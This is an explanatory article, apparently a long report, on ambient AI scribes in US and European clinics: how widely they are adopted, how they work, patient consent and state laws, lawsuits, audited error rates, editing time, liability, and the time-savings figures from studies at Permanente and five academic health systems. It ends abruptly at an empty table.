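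It is not clear whether all 68% had a working tool. Garewal describes the survey's overall figure, 75%, as health systems that "have implemented or plan to implement" at least one AI product, while Asser (2026), in the trade publication HealthLeaders, describes it as systems "now using" AI, up from 59% in 2025. If Garewal's wording is accurate, the 68% may also include systems that only planned to use a tool. Accounts of the survey agree that clinical note-taking ranked among the most widely adopted applications in both years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

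### Why hospitals report more scribes than physicians do

In the AHA survey, a hospital could report having a scribe whether a single clinic was trying the software or every department had it. Yang and Graetz counted a hospital if its health system had a product or was installing one, so a system with 20 hospitals and a scribe in two of them would add 20 to the total. They list partial rollouts as a limitation of their study.

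Even a full rollout only gives clinicians access to a scribe. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes how one academic health system made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians in its clinics and emergency departments at once on 15 January 2025. An executive there could truthfully have reported adoption that morning, before most of the clinicians had tried it. If Doximity had asked the clinicians, their answers would have depended on whether they had switched it on.

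Studies of scribes have the same problem. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, notes that researchers define "adoption" in different ways, and that some benefits depend on the share of visits at which clinicians use the tool.

The two kinds of survey also cover different physicians, because hospital surveys miss the many US physicians who work in independent practices. These practices have to pay for scribes themselves. The AMA's *Ready for health AI?* reports that 72% of employed physicians and 64% of those in private practice said in an earlier AMA survey that they used AI of any kind, though both figures probably include physicians who were unsure. Margaret Lozovatsky, who leads the AMA's work on digital health, attributed the gap partly to cost, which employers often help to cover, and expected it to narrow as prices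 fall.

In hospitals, scribes are of little use to pathologists or to surgeons in the operating theatre. A survey of individuals would count these physicians as non-users, even though their hospital counts as an adopter.

The figures can all be roughly right, because a hospital figure of 73% is compatible with a physician figure below 30%. If 73% of physicians worked somewhere with a scribe and 40% of those physicians used it, 29% of all physicians would be users, which is Doximity's figure. The 40% is only an illustration, because hospitals differ greatly in size and many physicians do not work in one. Only the physician figure measures how many doctors have software drafting their notes.

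## How an ambient scribe turns a visit into a note

An ambient scribe runs several programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the recording of a visit into text, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, turns that text into a note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes this sequence, which the table splits into smaller steps.

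| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | An explanation of the tool | The patient's yes or no | Asks, and notes the answer in the chart |
| Recording | The conversation | An audio file | Starts the app and says examination findings aloud |
| Speech recognition | The audio | The words spoken, as text | Nothing |
| Speaker labelling | The audio and the text | A transcript that attributes each remark to a speaker | Nothing |
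| Selection and summary | The transcript and, in some products, the patient's existing record | The points worth keeping, in clinical language | Nothing |
| Template | Those points | A draft under the usual headings | Chooses the template beforehand |
| Transfer | The draft | Text in the EHR | Pastes it in, or lets the software insert it |
| Review and signature | The draft | The final note | Corrects, completes and signs |

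Clinicians can review the draft before or after it enters the EHR. In a 2024 pilot at the University of Chicago, clinicians recorded visits on their own devices with an app from Abridge, edited the draft and then moved it into the EHR, according to *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. When the scribe works inside the EHR, the draft is already there when the clinician reads it.

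### An invented visit

In a hypothetical visit, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about her right knee. He asks permission to record, she agrees, and he lays his phone on the desk. She says the knee has hurt for three weeks, mostly on the stairs, and that she did not fall or twist it. He asks about fever and she answers "uh-uh". She talks for a minute about her grandson's school play. Then she says her sister offered her some naproxen, a common painkiller, but that stuff once gave her hives.

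The doctor examines the knee and says it is slightly swollen and tender on the inner side. He then tests the ligaments without commenting. He tells her she probably has early osteoarthritis, recommends acetaminophen and physical therapy, says he wants an X-ray, and asks her to come back in six weeks.

The speech recogniser works only from sound. O'Kane and colleagues report that such systems often mistranscribe or omit short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If that happened here, the transcript would contain a question about fever with no answer. The software must also identify who is speaking, a step called diarisation. If it labelled the speaker wrongly, the transcript could attribute the patient's hives to the doctor.

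The LLM then selects what belongs in the note. It should drop the school play and keep the naproxen, even though the patient mentioned the drug only in passing and never said "allergy". Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, considers this sorting the real advance over older voice software. The sorting requires judgement, and products do it differently. In comparisons that O'Kane and colleagues cite, only 35.8% of statements were consistent when different scribes processed the same encounter.

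The draft for the knee patient might look like this:

| Heading | Draft text | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Right knee pain for three weeks | The patient's account |
| History | Worse on stairs. No fall or twisting injury. No fever. | The patient's account, and "uh-uh" |
| Allergies | Naproxen (hives) | The remark about her sister |
| Examination | Right knee mildly swollen, tender on the inner side | What the doctor said aloud |
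| Assessment | Probable early osteoarthritis | What the doctor told the patient |
| Plan | Acetaminophen, physical therapy, X-ray, return in six weeks | What the doctor told the patient |

Before signing the note, the doctor types in the ligament test, which is missing because he never mentioned it. He also adds naproxen to the allergy list in the EHR. The draft mentions the allergy only as text, and the EHR typically checks the list when someone prescribes a drug. Without that entry, a colleague who later ordered ibuprofen, a related painkiller, might get no warning.

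In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) list what clinicians must verify before signing a note: medications, doses, allergies, negations (such as "no fever"), side of the body (left or right), and the assessment and plan. O'Kane and colleagues reported that editing each draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

Clinicians vary widely in how much of a scribe's draft they change. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a 2025 pilot among nurse practitioners and other non-physician clinicians, who used a scribe at 5,403 of 8,100 visits. They kept 78% of its text on average, but individual clinicians ranged from 20% to 93%. The vendor calls this measure "effort reduction", but a high percentage can mean either that the draft was good or that the clinician signed it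 without reading it.

### Dictation and human scribes compared

Dictation software only has to transcribe what the physician chooses to say. If the knee doctor had dictated his note, he would probably have included the ligament test, but he might have forgotten the naproxen. Haimovich and Fazel point out that an ambient scribe both transcribes and interprets a conversation, so it can leave out a detail, attribute it to the wrong person or invent one. They therefore advise against applying evidence on older speech recognition to every new scribe.

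A human scribe in the room would have seen the ligament test and could have asked about the result. Because the software can only hear the visit, some doctors have changed how they examine patients. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) describes Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania who now says her findings aloud as she goes, such as that she hears no murmur in the artery under the jaw. Her patients find this interesting. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon in Minnesota, prefers to stay quiet during uncomfortable examinations, when unfamiliar terms might frighten the patient, and records her findings after the visit.

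Gerke and Simon (2025) explain in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that the makers of early ambient tools sent recordings to human reviewers, a step that newer tools skip.

### The main products and the EHR

Microsoft sells a scribe called DAX Copilot, and Pittsburgh-based Abridge sells one under its own name. Both scribes connect closely to large EHRs and often cost several hundred dollars per clinician per month, according to Medical Economics. Ambience, another US company, competes with Microsoft and Abridge for health system customers. Nabla charges more than $100 a month. Stand-alone apps start at about $40, and some have free tiers that usually cap the number of notes.

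EHR vendors have also entered the market. Andrews reports that Epic was piloting a scribe in January 2026 and announced it the following month as AI Charting. Its competitor athenahealth has launched athenaAmbient.

Much of the price difference comes from the connection to the EHR. Without it, the clinician opens a separate app and pastes the result into the record. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which signing in and starting a scribe took four to seven steps, and most products required copying and pasting. An integrated scribe can put each part of the draft in the right place in the record and draw on information already there. For the knee patient, it might find an X-ray from last year that nobody mentioned during the visit.

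Small practices often cannot afford an integrated scribe. Melissa Lucarelli, a family physician in rural Wisconsin, told a panel that one would cost her three-provider practice $1,500 a month, Medical Economics reports. She decided to wait, hoping the EHR would eventually include AI.

### Asking the patient

Clinicians usually ask for permission at the start of the visit, in a few sentences. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) suggests telling patients that a secure AI tool will record the conversation and draft a note, that the clinician will review it, and that refusing will not affect their care. Akula (2026), in *Beyond AI Scribes*, an opinion piece, describes a Texas practice that built the question into its workflow, so that recording cannot start until the patient chooses yes. (Two of its 27 clinicians declined to use the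 scribe themselves because they worried about confidentiality.)

Few patients refuse the use of an ambient scribe. Medical Economics reports that fewer than 10% refused in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) cites a refusal rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system.

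Those rates probably depend on how much patients know. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, who had already had visits with a scribe. After a brief explanation, 84 (81.6%) consented. When the explanation also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) consented. These patients were answering a paid survey through an app, and they might find it harder to refuse their own doctor in person. They were also fairly young and well educated.

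Of the same 103 patients, 61 did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. But Abridge's system sends recordings to external servers for processing, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*. The Californian sample script does not mention the vendor, so a patient could agree to the scribe without knowing that the vendor might have their data, which was what most worried the New York patients.

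Refusal rates also leave out patients whom nobody asked. Some NYU clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they relied on a "gut feeling" about who would dislike the tool. The physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also chose not to mention the scribe at some visits. Many struggled to answer questions about where the data went, and patients sometimes wanted the scribe turned off partway through a visit. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which only 59% of general practitioners routinely sought consent.

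### What state law requires

Most state laws on recording predate AI scribes, and they differ on how many people must agree. California requires everyone's consent, so the California Telehealth Resource Center tells clinicians to get explicit permission at every visit from each person in the room or on the call, including relatives. Spoken consent is enough, but clinicians can't rely on a sign in the waiting room or on compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, instead. New York generally requires the consent of only one party to a conversation and had no law specifically on ambient tools as of July 2026, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools*. A New York clinician's own consent to the recording therefore usually satisfies the state's eavesdropping law.

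Few states have written rules specifically for scribes, and their requirements differ. Since 1 August 2026, Louisiana has required clinicians to tell patients aloud before recording any part of a visit for AI transcription. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* explains that the original bill would have required the patient's consent, but the final law requires only disclosure. Clinicians who violate the law risk discipline by their licensing board.

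Rhode Island went further in June with a law that requires providers to notify patients and let them opt out, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026). Maine requires consent only when mental health professionals use recording tools, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A Texas law concerns diagnosis more than recording. It requires practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment to tell the patient and review all the records the AI creates, according to an American Medical Association legislative update.

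### Lawsuits over recording

In late November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system. He alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent, and that he found out by reading his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). A template that inserted a standard sentence about consent into every note could cause this without anyone intending to lie.

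Patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California on 8 April 2026, again over Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. They are suing under the Federal Wiretap Act and California laws on privacy, medical confidentiality and unfair competition. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website provides scripts for obtaining consent, so the dispute is largely about how the clinics used the tool. The Sharp case was still open that spring, and neither court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

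More suits followed in the autumn. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reported in November on a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Later that month, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) described a federal suit against Dayton Children's Hospital. A parent alleges that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. The second allegation goes beyond the missing consent in the Sharp case, because a patient who agrees to a recording for a note has not necessarily agreed to its use in training AI.

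One court has ruled on whether patients can have the recording. Gail Raphael, a patient in Washington State, asked for the audio of a telehealth visit that ended with her physician withdrawing from her care. On 7 August 2026 a trial judge found that the clinic used the DAX recording for an "administrative purpose", which exempts it from the state's law on access to medical records. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the AMA had filed a brief arguing for this outcome. Courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling, and other states word their laws differently. A clinic may also no longer have the recording, since some products delete the audio automatically.

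### Codes, orders and prior authorisation

Many scribes now also use the visit transcript to draft summaries for patients, flag care gaps (recommended tests or treatments that a patient has not had) and suggest billing codes. The suggested codes could raise bills. Haimovich and Fazel recommend putting them through the same checks as any other codes.

Vendors are also extending their tools to orders. Akula describes tools that prepare an order for the physician to sign, or draft a request for prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before they pay for some treatments. In August 2025, Abridge (2025) announced that it was working with Highmark Health on prior authorisation during the conversation between physician and patient. Highmark owns both a 14-hospital system, which submits such requests, and an insurer, which reviews them.

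US device law may treat these functions differently from writing a note. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted administrative software in 2016, along with some programs that advise clinicians. Akula says that under guidance the FDA revised in January 2026, advisory software is exempt only if the clinician can independently verify the reasoning behind its advice. Most scribes only document visits, so Akula considers them unregulated, but expects order-writing features to make the distinction less clear.

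The knee visit shows where the line between clerical software and a medical device might fall. If the doctor says he wants an X-ray and the software queues one, it has carried out his decision, which is close to clerical work. If it also queues a cholesterol-lowering statin that nobody mentioned, because the patient's record lists diabetes, it has recommended a treatment. The doctor can check the reasoning if the software displays the diagnosis and the guideline it relied on. The case for treating the software as a medical device is much stronger if it shows only an order awaiting a signature, because he then has no way to check.

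## Errors in draft notes, and who answers for them

The main errors in draft notes are leaving out something important, inventing something nobody said, attributing a statement to the wrong person, and getting a detail such as a dose wrong. The table gives an example of each from two audits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at the University of California, Davis, check drafts from their own visits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes.

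| Error | What happened at the visit | What the draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient described weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication | None of this |
| Invention | On a telephone call, the clinician said that an examination was not possible | A physical examination describing the patient's rash |
| Wrong person | The patient's spouse took medication for anxiety | The medication, listed as the patient's |
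| Wrong detail | The clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | "500mg up to four times daily", half the dose |

Scribes also make errors when doctors think aloud, offer choices or change their minds, because the note should record only what they decided. Fox and colleagues found a draft that recorded a heart tracing as done when the practice still had to arrange it. Another draft recorded a thumb splint as fitted, although the clinician had immediately dropped the idea and chosen a wrist brace.

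A scribe can also copy someone else's mistake. In simulated visits reported in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two products carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. When the interpreter misinterpreted the patient's words, the products carried over 8 and 10 of 10 errors. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language is unlikely to spot these errors when reviewing the note.

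### How often drafts are wrong

Taylor and colleagues provide some of the best error figures from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was misstated or misattributed in 9.3%. Overall, 32% had at least one problem.

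Most of the problems were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. The physicians judged from memory, though, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so the sample may not be typical. The products have also changed since 2024.

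Fox and colleagues tested newer versions in June and August 2026. The three scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, none involving real patients. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of two AI models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important possible errors. The panel upheld 618, and 31.3% of notes contained at least one. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which could have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes contained an upheld error.

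Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 errors, and the other, who had no part in it, upheld all 12. But they also accepted as real all 13 possible errors they saw that the panel had rejected, so either the panel was very strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

Both audits found problems in about a third of notes, but this match is a coincidence because the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the AI reviewer a more lenient instruction, the share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found invented information in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits.

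In the randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians reported how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives average answers of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, and the researchers describe both as "occasionally". These answers cannot include errors that the physicians missed. The researchers recorded one mild adverse event.

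User complaints show which errors bother clinicians, but not how common those errors are. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback on 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Only 55 of 470 physicians left written comments, and one physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication and 9.5% concerned statements attributed to the wrong person. Medication and allergy errors were also the largest group in Fox and colleagues' audit.

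### Human notes compared

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit.

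For a visit about low back pain, human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. That was the largest gap among the five visits, since epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the maximum at about 23 points. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included a speaker with an accent, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks.

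The clinicians in this experiment had no patient to look after while they wrote, so their notes may be better than those a physician writes after a full clinic. The AI notes were also unedited drafts. Other comparisons are more favourable to AI notes. O'Kane and colleagues found that they score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. Reddy's experiment is good evidence that AI drafts need editing, but weaker evidence that using a scribe makes the signed note worse.

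### What checking costs

The time clinicians spend checking drafts reduces the time the scribe saves. The largest set of editing data comes from Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found a median editing time of 93 seconds per note. At 20 visits a day, that would come to 31 minutes. Some of the authors work for Tandem Health, which sells the scribe, but the researcher who did the statistical analysis does not.

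The 93 seconds run from the first edit to the last, so they include any interruptions but leave out the time spent reading before the first change. Editing did not get faster with practice, with a median of 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months and 84.5 afterwards. The clinicians had already had about five hours of training, so they may have learned most of what they needed before the measurements began.

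Sanmark and colleagues also left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, more than a third of the 376,596 in the original data. Clinicians may have accepted these drafts unchanged, corrected them later in the EHR, or discarded them and started again. The researchers could not tell which had happened, so they could not tell whether these drafts had saved clinicians a lot of work or none. They also did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

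*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that just reading the study's 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. Clinicians added 18,140 words to those drafts and deleted 2,274. The drafts evidently lacked much that clinicians wanted in the notes, though some of it may never have been said aloud.

Omissions are also the hardest errors to catch, because the clinician has to spot them from memory, not just by reading the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that relying on memory brings back part of the work the scribe was meant to remove. Another AI system cannot yet reliably do this check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), nearly all the AI checkers tested could verify what a note contained but did little better than chance at detecting omissions.

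A fluent draft is tempting to sign quickly. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a moisturising cream, but the draft listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both are plausible for a skin complaint, so a tired reader could easily miss the error. People also tend to trust automated output too much, which is known as automation bias.

Physicians at UC Davis changed 9% of the words in the median note, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of notes unedited, which is not alarming in itself, since they found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 41% of the 141 scribe users said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

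In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues (2026) report 87–89% agreement between drafts and the text clinicians approved, across 2.3 million visits. They caution that this measures similarity, not accuracy. A clinician who approved a wrong draft without reading it would raise the figure.

Studies of time savings have the same weakness, because a physician who signs without reading saves the most time. Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026) reports on a study of 902 physicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts that found savings but did not examine the quality of the notes. The study therefore cannot show how much of the savings came from better drafts and how much from less checking.

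### Longer notes

Scribes can also make notes longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) reported on a study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time documenting but produced longer notes. TechTarget describes an earlier study that also linked scribes to longer notes. However, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found notes 690 characters shorter with a scribe. The effect may depend on what the scribe replaces, since a draft is likely to be longer than a few hurried typed lines but could well be shorter than a note full of template text.

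A longer note takes every later reader more time. At about 240 words a minute, the speed implied by the emergency department estimate above, an extra 100 words takes 25 seconds to read. If five colleagues read the note over the following year, they spend a total of about two minutes on those words.

Studies that measure only the writer's documentation time miss the time colleagues spend reading longer notes. Comparing total EHR time between clinicians with and without a scribe could even make the scribe look better than it is, if those without one spend longer reading the notes it produces. Extra length is worth having when it preserves something the physician would have left out, such as a patient's remark about an old drug reaction, but it can also force the reader to search for the plan.

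### Who is responsible

The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents, even if software drafted it. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) describes responsibility for the record's accuracy as "firmly human", and the Spanish hospitals also require clinicians to validate each note. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submitting it.

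This arrangement depends heavily on the physician's signature, though the physician may have had no say in which scribe the hospital bought and usually cannot see how it works. If a patient later sues over a wrong dose, the EHR's audit log could show that the physician signed the draft seconds after opening it. It would be harder to show that the physician had read the draft carefully and still missed the error. Half of the UK scribe users were "slightly concerned" about this kind of legal risk.

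The AMA asked 1,419 US physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with 31% of physicians putting them at the top, compared with about 14% if physicians had no preference among the seven. Monitoring AI tools after their release came second on average, and closer oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration came third.

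New requirements on patient consent and on telling patients about AI ranked last, though most of the new state laws on scribes deal with these subjects. The AMA's question covered all medical AI, so a physician worried about liability may have been thinking of software that suggests a diagnosis. Liability is still a concern with scribes, because a physician can be blamed for an error the scribe software introduced.

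Of the 1,490 physicians who answered, 88% considered it important that a trusted body validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 66% called this very important. Only 44% thought it important that physicians they knew used the tool. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the top requirements.

No US regulator routinely provides that validation, because most scribes fall outside medical device rules. Sweden treats the Tandem scribe as a medical device, though in the lowest-risk class, and the scribe's safeguards include monthly audits for invented or omitted information. A US hospital has to rely on published studies, the vendor's figures or a pilot like the one at UC Davis.

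A physician who signs up for a scribe independently has even less support. This may help explain why 71% of the AMA's respondents worried about privacy with tools their institution had not supplied, compared with 42% for tools it had. An employer can check where a vendor stores recordings and negotiate a contract, which a doctor in solo practice may struggle to do. Still, 42% is a lot of concern about software an institution has approved. Privacy was also the only one of ten areas in which more physicians expected AI to do harm than good.

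### Whether physicians lose something by not writing

In the same survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills. 70% were very or somewhat concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), compared with 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Physicians in their first ten years of practice were more worried about their own skills (35%) than those with over 30 years' experience (21%). The AMA asked about AI tools in general, so these answers may have little to do with scribes.

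The argument against handing over the note is that writing it is part of clinical reasoning. A physician who has to set out the findings and commit to an explanation may notice something that does not fit. The family doctor in the invented knee visit might write "no injury" next to "swollen" and reconsider gout. Researchers in the study that TechTarget covered warned that drafts could give clinicians fewer opportunities to reflect while writing, and so fewer chances to catch a missed diagnosis.

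One counterargument is that much of a note is clerical. Restating the patient's history and listing medications take time but little thought, and many physicians already fill notes with template text. Typing can also interfere with thinking. Some UCSF physicians told Dai and colleagues that a scribe prevented the mistakes they made when they tried to listen and take notes at the same time.

The argument about reasoning is strongest for the assessment and plan, where the physician has to decide what is wrong and what to do, and much weaker for the history. An experienced physician could write the assessment unaided and let the scribe draft the history. The physician would still do most of the thinking and probably save much of the time.

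Trainees are a harder case, because they are still learning which parts of a history matter. A trainee who starts from a draft practises correcting the scribe's selection instead of making their own. It is unknown whether this leads to worse doctors, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists long-term cognitive effects among the questions that need research. Trainees may also be keener on scribes than their seniors are. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe, compared with 9 of 40 consultants, and the trainees produced three-quarters of the notes.

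## The time savings HIT Consultant cited

HIT Consultant published Garewal's analysis on 31 July 2026 and updated it on 2 August. The analysis opens with the AMA's 81% figure and then cites two results for scribes. At The Permanente Medical Group (TPMG), whose physicians treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, scribes saved about 15,791 hours of documentation. At five academic medical centres, they saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care.

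The two figures are in different units. When both are converted to time per visit, the second saving is larger, although Garewal presents the first as real progress and the second as a "more measured outcome" from controlled research. Neither figure applies to the AMA's 81%, most of whom probably had no scribe.

### 15,791 hours at Permanente

Garewal links to a briefing by the Advisory Board, a healthcare research company, but the figures come from an article in the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. Becker's Hospital Review's *16K hours saved* dates that article to March 2025. Feldheim (2025) gives the underlying counts in a story for the AMA's news service, *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*. Over 63 weeks, from October 2023 to December 2024, 7,260 physicians used a scribe at 2,576,627 visits. To estimate the hours saved, the researchers compared these physicians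 with colleagues who did not use a scribe.

The 15,791 hours saved average about 22 seconds per visit. They average about two hours and ten minutes per physician over the whole period, or about two minutes a week.

The group also expressed the total as 1,794 working days, which Feldheim describes as eight-hour days. Eight-hour days would give a total of 1,974, so the researchers probably assumed a day of about 8.8 hours. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* calls this "nearly five years of work hours", which is true only for someone who works 365 days a year. The average saving was a quarter of a working day for each of the 7,260 physicians.

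These averages don't show how much frequent and occasional users differed. The top third of users accounted for 89% of the scribe's activations, or roughly 950 visits each. According to Permanente Medicine, frequent users also saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others. If both figures hold for the 15,791 hours, a frequent user saved about 24 seconds a visit and an occasional user about 9. Over 63 weeks, a frequent user would have saved around six hours, or only about six minutes a week.

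In 2024 the AMA ran a story about the same rollout under the headline "AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day". A doctor with 20 visits a day would have to save three minutes a visit to save an hour. Saving 22 seconds a visit would add up to about seven minutes a day.

The comparison with non-users explains part of that gap. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* gives before-and-after figures for a group of 3,442 physicians, the number who took part in TPMG's ten-week pilot. Their time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit, which looks like a saving of 30 seconds. However, non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes without a scribe. The scribe can take credit only for the difference, about 12 seconds. (With figures rounded to a tenth of a minute, it could be anything from 0 to 24.)

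Feldheim also reports that users worked less outside 7 am to 7 pm than non-users, and spent less time on orders and slightly more on the inbox. But users chose to use the scribe, and those most likely to do so already spent longer on notes and saw fewer patients a day, so they had more time to save.

The findings that 84% of physicians reported better communication and 82% reported better work satisfaction come from a survey, not from the logs of 7,260 physicians. Kaiser Permanente received 102 responses from adult and family medicine physicians, so the margin of error would be about seven points even if the sample were random. It also reports 88% for what seems to be the same question about visits.

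The respondents also used the scribe unusually often. Of those 102, 63% used it at every in-person visit. Among all 7,260 users, fewer than half (3,447) reached 100 visits with it in the 63 weeks. Some of the difference is because primary care physicians used it more than most, but physicians who liked the scribe were probably also more willing to respond.

### The study of five academic systems

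Garewal's second result comes from the *JAMA* study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which describes its comparison group in much more detail. They collected monthly Epic logs for 8,581 clinicians at Mass General Brigham, Emory Healthcare, Yale New Haven Health, and the University of California's health systems in San Francisco and Davis. Garewal's "1,800 clinicians" are the 1,809 who received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The other 6,772, who did not receive one, were the comparison group.

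An adopter in this study is any clinician who received access to the scribe, whether or not they used it. Someone who tried it twice and gave up still counts as an adopter in every later month. This makes the average saving smaller than it would be at visits where the scribe was running, but closer to what a health system gets when it buys licences, because it includes clinicians the scribe did not suit.

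Rotenstein and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among everyone else over the same period. For documentation, adopters went from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per 8 scheduled patient hours, while non-adopters went from 2.55 to 2.66. The simplest version of the calculation is:

(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes less

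Adopters' documentation time fell by only about seven minutes. The rest of the 13-minute difference comes from non-adopters, whose documentation time rose. So the comparison group makes the scribe look better here, but it made the scribe look worse in the Permanente pilot.

The published estimates come from a fuller model:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + b·Aᵢₜ + c·vᵢₜ + error

In this equation, y is clinician i's logged time in month t. The term a is that clinician's usual level, which removes lasting differences between clinicians, such as typing speed. The term m is whatever affected everyone that month, such as a change to the EHR. A is 1 once the clinician has access and 0 before, and v is the number of weekly visits. The estimate of interest is b, the change in logged time that came with access.

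| Outcome | Adopters, before and after | Non-adopters, before and after | Estimated effect of access (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
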